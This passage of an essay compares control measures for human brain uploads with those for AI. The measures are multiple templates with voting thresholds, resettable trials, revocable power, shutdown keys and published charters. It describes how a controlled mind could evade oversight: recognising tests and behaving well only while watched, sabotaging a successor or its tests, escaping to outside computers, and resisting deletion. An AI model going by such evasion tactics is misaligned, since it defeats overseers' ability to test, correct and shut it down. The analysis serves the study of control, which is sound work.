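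Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, was harder to reassure. He feared that some people would do terrible things with the resources of whole stars or galaxies, and that others would waste those resources through bad philosophy. The author suggested choosing the first uploads for their philosophical competence. Dai answered that this would create a political problem, since such people are much more likely than the public to be atheists, and many people would object to being ruled by minds so unlike their own.

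Dai preferred to pause AI development for decades, until people understand how to make reliable progress in philosophy, and only then build a very capable AI adviser. He called uploading carefully selected people "somewhat ok albeit a lot scarier", because power might corrupt them or careful reflection might lead even good people to selfish values. If reflection does have that effect, screening for thoughtful candidates could make things worse.

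He also asked why the first uploads would share their position with anyone once they had power. The author said that if he were among them, he would probably upload many others in a second batch and wouldn't try to rule alone. He may well mean it, but a laboratory would hear the same promise from every candidate, and the experiments with students suggest that sincere people can abandon a rule soon after endorsing it.

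The two men were partly comparing uploads with different alternatives. Dai compared them with a long pause, which the author thinks governments couldn't sustain as computing gets cheaper. The author compared them with AI that kills everyone, and said he could accept losing 10 or 20% of humanity's potential to avoid that. If the choice is between a carefully chosen person and an AI that nobody knows how to control, the person seems the better choice. *3. Uploading* describes uploading as more dangerous than AI, but it mainly covers a scenario in which many uploads race to improve themselves, with no well-aligned AI to restrain them.

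Comparing an upload with an AI means considering how bad each disaster could be as well as how likely it is. An indifferent AI might kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing its goals, whereas a cruel upload might keep people alive to hurt them. Signs of sadism are therefore a strong reason to reject a candidate, even if the upload is much less likely to go wrong, though the absence of such signs is a weaker reason to trust one.

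## What protects against a bad choice that screening missed?

A laboratory that depends on one template has no other safeguard if its screening was wrong about her. It could instead use several templates, test each upload before trusting her, make her powers temporary, or bind her to published rules. These safeguards all still depend on somebody's character, though most depend on it less than copying one person does.

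### Nine templates instead of one

Suppose a laboratory uploads nine people, each of whom independently has a 5% chance of being dangerous despite passing every check. If the nine decide by majority vote, dangerous members can control the group only if there are at least five of them. The chance of exactly k dangerous members is

C(9, k) × 0.05^k × 0.95^(9−k)

where C(9, k) is the number of ways to pick k people out of nine. Adding up the results for five to nine members gives about 0.003%, or one in 30,000. But the chance that at least one of the nine is dangerous is 1 − 0.95^9, or 37%. If any member can do terrible harm alone, for example by copying herself onto outside computers, nine templates are much riskier than one.

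The voting rule matters as much as the number of members, because dangerous members might want either to force a decision through or to block one, such as an order to shut down a copy.

| Votes needed to act | Chance that dangerous members can force a decision | Chance that they can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Almost none |
| 2 | 7% | Almost none |
| 5 | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| 8 | Almost none | 7% |
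| 9 | Almost none | 37% |

A laboratory could require different numbers of votes for different decisions. If giving the copies more power took eight votes and shutting them down took two, dangerous members could hardly ever expand the copies' power or prevent a shutdown. But there would be a 7% chance that two of them could shut everything down out of spite. Votes would have to belong to templates, not copies, because otherwise a member could copy herself into a majority.

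People who guard nuclear sites face a similar trade-off. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards can make a site less safe. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn (2004) agrees that a larger force is more likely to include a traitor, but says it can post two people wherever one alone could cause a catastrophe. If three attackers face five guards, one guard changing sides puts the defenders in serious trouble, but it should make little difference to a force of 20.

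Bunn adds that employers who hire guards in a hurry may check them less carefully. A laboratory that went from one template to nine could make the same mistake by spreading its investigators too thin. Sagan also suggests that guards may slack off when they have colleagues to rely on. In one of his illustrations, the effect is so strong that six guards achieve nothing. Bunn shows that a larger force does much better under milder assumptions, although beyond some size extra guards add little or even make the site less safe. He notes that there are no public data on how strong the effect is. Overseers of an AI system could easily slack off too, each assuming that the other eight had read the logs.

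### Good people acting alone

A lone member can also do great harm with good intentions. In 1859 a wealthy Australian landowner released a dozen or two rabbits for hunting, expecting them to do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse*, use this example to show that when several people can each act without the others' agreement, a plan goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic about it.

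If each of N well-meaning people has a probability p of mistaking a harmful plan for a good one, the chance that somebody carries it out is 1 − (1 − p)^N. In one example p is about 16%, so the chance is roughly 50% with four people. With nine people it rises to 79%, but the chance that a majority would make the mistake is only 0.7%. Screening for dark traits would not reduce this risk, because nobody in the example is malicious.

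Bostrom and colleagues recommend that people in this position share what they know and, if they still disagree, defer to the group or to existing laws. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* objects that the historical record doesn't support such a principle, and says Bostrom and colleagues concede this. A rule against acting alone would have silenced many whistleblowers.

A laboratory can avoid most of this dispute by letting any member raise an alarm but none extend the group's powers alone. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, proposes something similar for states that distrust each other. Joint teams, with copies from each side's uploads, would inspect both countries, and every member could independently alert the world. Their messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them. The team could keep a secret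 only if every member cooperated. However, one dishonest member could raise false alarms, and a team of nine has a 37% chance of including at least one.

### When all nine share a flaw

The 0.003% figure depends on the assumption that the nine risks are independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* explains why a similar assumption usually fails for voters. Even if they vote in secret and never meet, they may have seen the same misleading evidence or learned to think about the problem in the same way, so they tend to be wrong together.

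The same thing can happen in screening. One easily charmed psychologist might assess all nine candidates, or somebody might leak the questions. The next table compares three cases in which each member's overall chance of being dangerous is 5%. In the second and third cases, there is a 10% chance that the screening has failed for everyone.

| Case | Dangerous majority | At least one dangerous member |
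|---|---|---|
| Independent risks | 0.003% | 37% |
| Each member's risk is 23% if screening failed, 3% if it worked | 0.35% | 31% |
| Each member's risk is 50% if screening failed, zero if it worked | 5% | 10% |

In the last case, a majority vote among nine templates is no safer than a single template. The chance that the group has at least one dangerous member falls, because dangerous people come in clusters.

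Recruiting all nine through one advertisement links their risks in much the same way. The laboratory doesn't know whether 3% or 25% of the people who answered are dangerous, but the same rate applies to every member. It could reduce the problem by finding some members through nominations and others by lottery, and by having separate teams assess them. If it learns that one member is dangerous, it should also treat that as evidence about the rest. In the second case, this discovery raises the risk for each of the others from 5% to about 12%.

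### Using flawed uploads to build better ones

Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that the first working uploads might be less like faithful copies of anybody than like brain-damaged amnesiacs whom engineers had altered bit by bit until they were productive. A company or state that waited for better uploads could lose an enormous advantage to a less patient rival. Shulman therefore proposes using the flawed uploads, under human supervision, to help develop better ones sooner.

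Supervision would limit how much uploads could help. Suppose a project would take human researchers ten years, and uploads can do the work a hundred times faster, in about five weeks. If checking the work takes people a twentieth as long as doing it would have taken them, the project takes about seven months. If checking takes a fifth as long, the project takes just over two years. These are still large gains, but far smaller than the one Salamon describes for uploads in general in *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman. She imagines a country with a four-year lead over its rivals running uploads a thousand times faster than people, which would give them 4,000 years of working time to design safety measures.

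The supervisors need help because they don't know how to build a trustworthy upload, so they may not recognise a subtly untrustworthy one. A hostile upload could leave a small flaw in her successor that looks like an ordinary engineering error, or design the test that the successor has to pass. The plan looks much safer for work with answers that people can check. For example, uploads could trace neurons through images of brain tissue, and the laboratory could mix in samples that people had already traced as a check. Uploads should be trusted least with deciding whether a new upload has a good character.

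Screening the original person would help less than usual here, because the damage and alterations came after the tests. It might even do harm if the supervisors became less careful because that person was known to be kind.

### An upload on trial

Shulman's 2010 paper suggests that before giving an upload any real authority, a laboratory could put copies of her in staged situations and watch what they do. Salamon points out that testers could restart her from the same state each time, which is impossible with a living person. She would not remember the previous test, so she couldn't learn from it what the testers wanted.

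This makes it possible to look for very rare failures. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that an upload gives in to one serious temptation in 100,000. Her chance of passing n staged temptations is (1 − 1/100,000)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 300,000. The situations would have to differ, since testers learn very little from replaying an identical scene. If each took an hour, they would take 34 years in total, but an upload running at a thousand times human speed could finish them in under two weeks.

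But she may realise that she is being tested. Bradley and Saad note in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) that an upload who recognises a test has good reason to behave well whatever she wants, because good behaviour gets her released. They compare her to a prisoner, who can obey the rules without sharing the prison's aims. If one fresh copy would recognise the test, the others probably would too, and 300,000 passes would be little better evidence than one.

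The obvious answer is to deceive her more thoroughly. The laboratory could make her think she has escaped or started her real job, and later keep her unsure whether the real job is another test. She would then have to behave well all the time, like a police officer who can't tell which temptations are staged, at least until she had enough power not to care whether she was being tested.

### What a trial does to the person in it

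If the upload is conscious, deceiving it this thoroughly is part of what makes a trial wrong. Bradley and Saad imagine a company that builds an upload called Emma from the brain scans of thousands of volunteers. The company makes her believe she has escaped, erases her memory when she behaves badly, and puts her through betrayal and bereavement to see whether she stays loyal. They list ten ways the company plausibly wrongs her: creating her for its own purposes, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, watching her constantly, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities, and denying her a political voice.

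The usual remedies achieve little. If the company saves a backup before deleting a copy, it creates more people whom it may one day destroy. Pleasant experiences don't cancel a wrong, just as having supported a colleague's pay rise doesn't justify punching her. Paying Emma would be better than not paying her, but she had no chance to look for another job. The company can't claim self-defence either, because it created the danger by creating her.

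Consent is more promising for a copy of one person than for Emma, whose agreement would mean little because the company shaped her wishes. Before being scanned, a person could agree to the trial, and even to being deceived, and the copy would remember agreeing. But a copy who changed her mind halfway through might not know she was in a trial, and asking to leave might be one of the behaviors the testers were watching for.

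The problem remains even if we doubt that uploads are conscious. Bradley and Saad think that even a 1% chance that Emma's interests matter as much as a human's would require the company to justify its treatment of her. In their story, the last stage of testing involves about ten billion years of experience, so a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100 million years of mistreatment. The 34 years in the example above are far fewer, but would still take up most of someone's adult life.

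Skipping the trial would put everyone else at risk. Bradley and Saad conclude that people should delay creating such minds until they can treat them properly. A laboratory that went ahead anyway could at least run an honest probation, in which the upload knows she is on trial, does real work with little authority, and can stop. This would be much kinder but would provide weaker evidence, because she would know when to behave.

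### Power that can be taken back

Limits on an upload's power help even if the trial was misleading. A laboratory could let each copy work for a day and then replace her with a fresh one from the same saved state. This would limit drift. It would also stop a copy from carrying out a plan that takes longer than a day, unless she could leave notes for her successors. But she couldn't do work that depends on long experience.

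People disagree about whether replacing her amounts to killing her. Shulman's 2010 paper cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that you would survive if a machine destroyed your body and built an identical one elsewhere, and slightly fewer towards the view that you would die. On the first view, deletion might be no worse than forgetting an evening. A copy who thought deletion would kill her would have a strong reason to escape, so the laboratory would want to know a template's view before scanning her.

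Choosing templates for their willingness to be deleted risks selecting fanatics, whom tests for dark traits are already likely to miss. Shulman gives the example of a soldier who would give her life for her country and might do so a hundred million times, but a fanatic could offer the same devotion.

Being able to switch uploads off helps a laboratory protect the world from a badly chosen template, but it also gives great power to whoever controls the saved states. Shulman warns that whoever controls them could staff an entire army, police force and bureaucracy with copies that never change their minds, and that this could produce "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism". Splitting the keys to the saved states among several organisations would help, as splitting votes does.

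Revocation also has to remain possible in practice. If copies of one person ran the hospitals and the electricity supply, switching them all off might do more harm than leaving them on, and the copies would know it. A laboratory could guard against this by capping the share of any vital service that copies of one person may run, and by regularly switching some of them off to check that the service still works without them.

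### Rules that anyone can read

Published principles could take some decisions away from the template. For example, a charter could say that no copy may command soldiers, control access to her own saved states or help choose the next template. People could criticise these rules before the scan and, as with the principles for language models, without judging anyone's character.

Somebody still has to apply the rules. An upload who enjoyed controlling others could lock people up and justify it with a principle that copies must protect people from serious harm. Companies use written principles to train language models, which helps to form the models' behaviour, but an upload's character comes from her brain, and she can read a charter and ignore it. The most useful rules for uploads are therefore ones that outsiders can check, such as a limit on how many copies may exist.

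Public criticism can also fail, because a company can publish its principles and ignore the replies, and because the public can be wrong. In Bradley and Saad's story, most people ignore or reject the idea that uploads are conscious. A charter written to please them might protect the public from Emma very well but do nothing for her.

### Good institutions or good people?

The philosopher Karl Popper proposed designing institutions so that "even incompetent and dishonest rulers cannot do too much harm", in a passage quoted in *Plato contra Popper on ‘Who should rule?’*. In The Economist's *The open society and its enemies revisited*, he treats "Who should rule?" as an old mistake of Plato's and says that quarrels over it led only to catastrophe. He would have thought that a laboratory searching for the perfect template was making the same mistake. On this view, a laboratory should assume that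 its screening has failed and design everything else to limit the harm.

James Madison, a main architect of the American constitution, thought that institutions alone couldn't protect against a bad choice. In a speech reproduced in *James Madison, June 20, 1788*, he called it a "chimerical idea" that any form of government could secure liberty without virtue in the people, and said that "no theoretical checks" can make us secure if nobody has any.

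The nine-person group suggests that both men were partly right. The next table again assumes that the members' risks are independent.

| Each member's chance of being dangerous | Chance of a dangerous majority |
|---|---|
| 2.5% | 0.0001% |
| 5% | 0.003% |
| 20% | 2% |
| 40% | 27% |
| 60% | 73% |

Popper's advice works very well in the upper rows. Even if a fifth of candidates are dangerous, which would be a very poor result for screening, a majority vote cuts the risk from 20% to 2%. But once more than half of candidates are dangerous, the group is worse than one person picked at random. Better screening is also more valuable when a vote follows it, because halving each member's chance of being dangerous from 5% to 2.5% makes a dangerous majority about 30 times less likely.

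Institutions can provide most of the protection against a badly chosen rater, whom a company can outvote and replace. They can do the same against a badly chosen upload only while people can still overrule her. If her copies became much more capable than everyone around them, the charter and the shutdown keys would work only as long as she chose to respect them.

Madison's speech also suggests that the laboratory should look at people other than the candidates. He said he put his confidence less in rulers than in the people who would choose them. In the laboratory, the people choosing are those who pick the templates, run the trials and hold the keys. Unlike an upload, they remain human, so others can check them every year and replace them if they go wrong.
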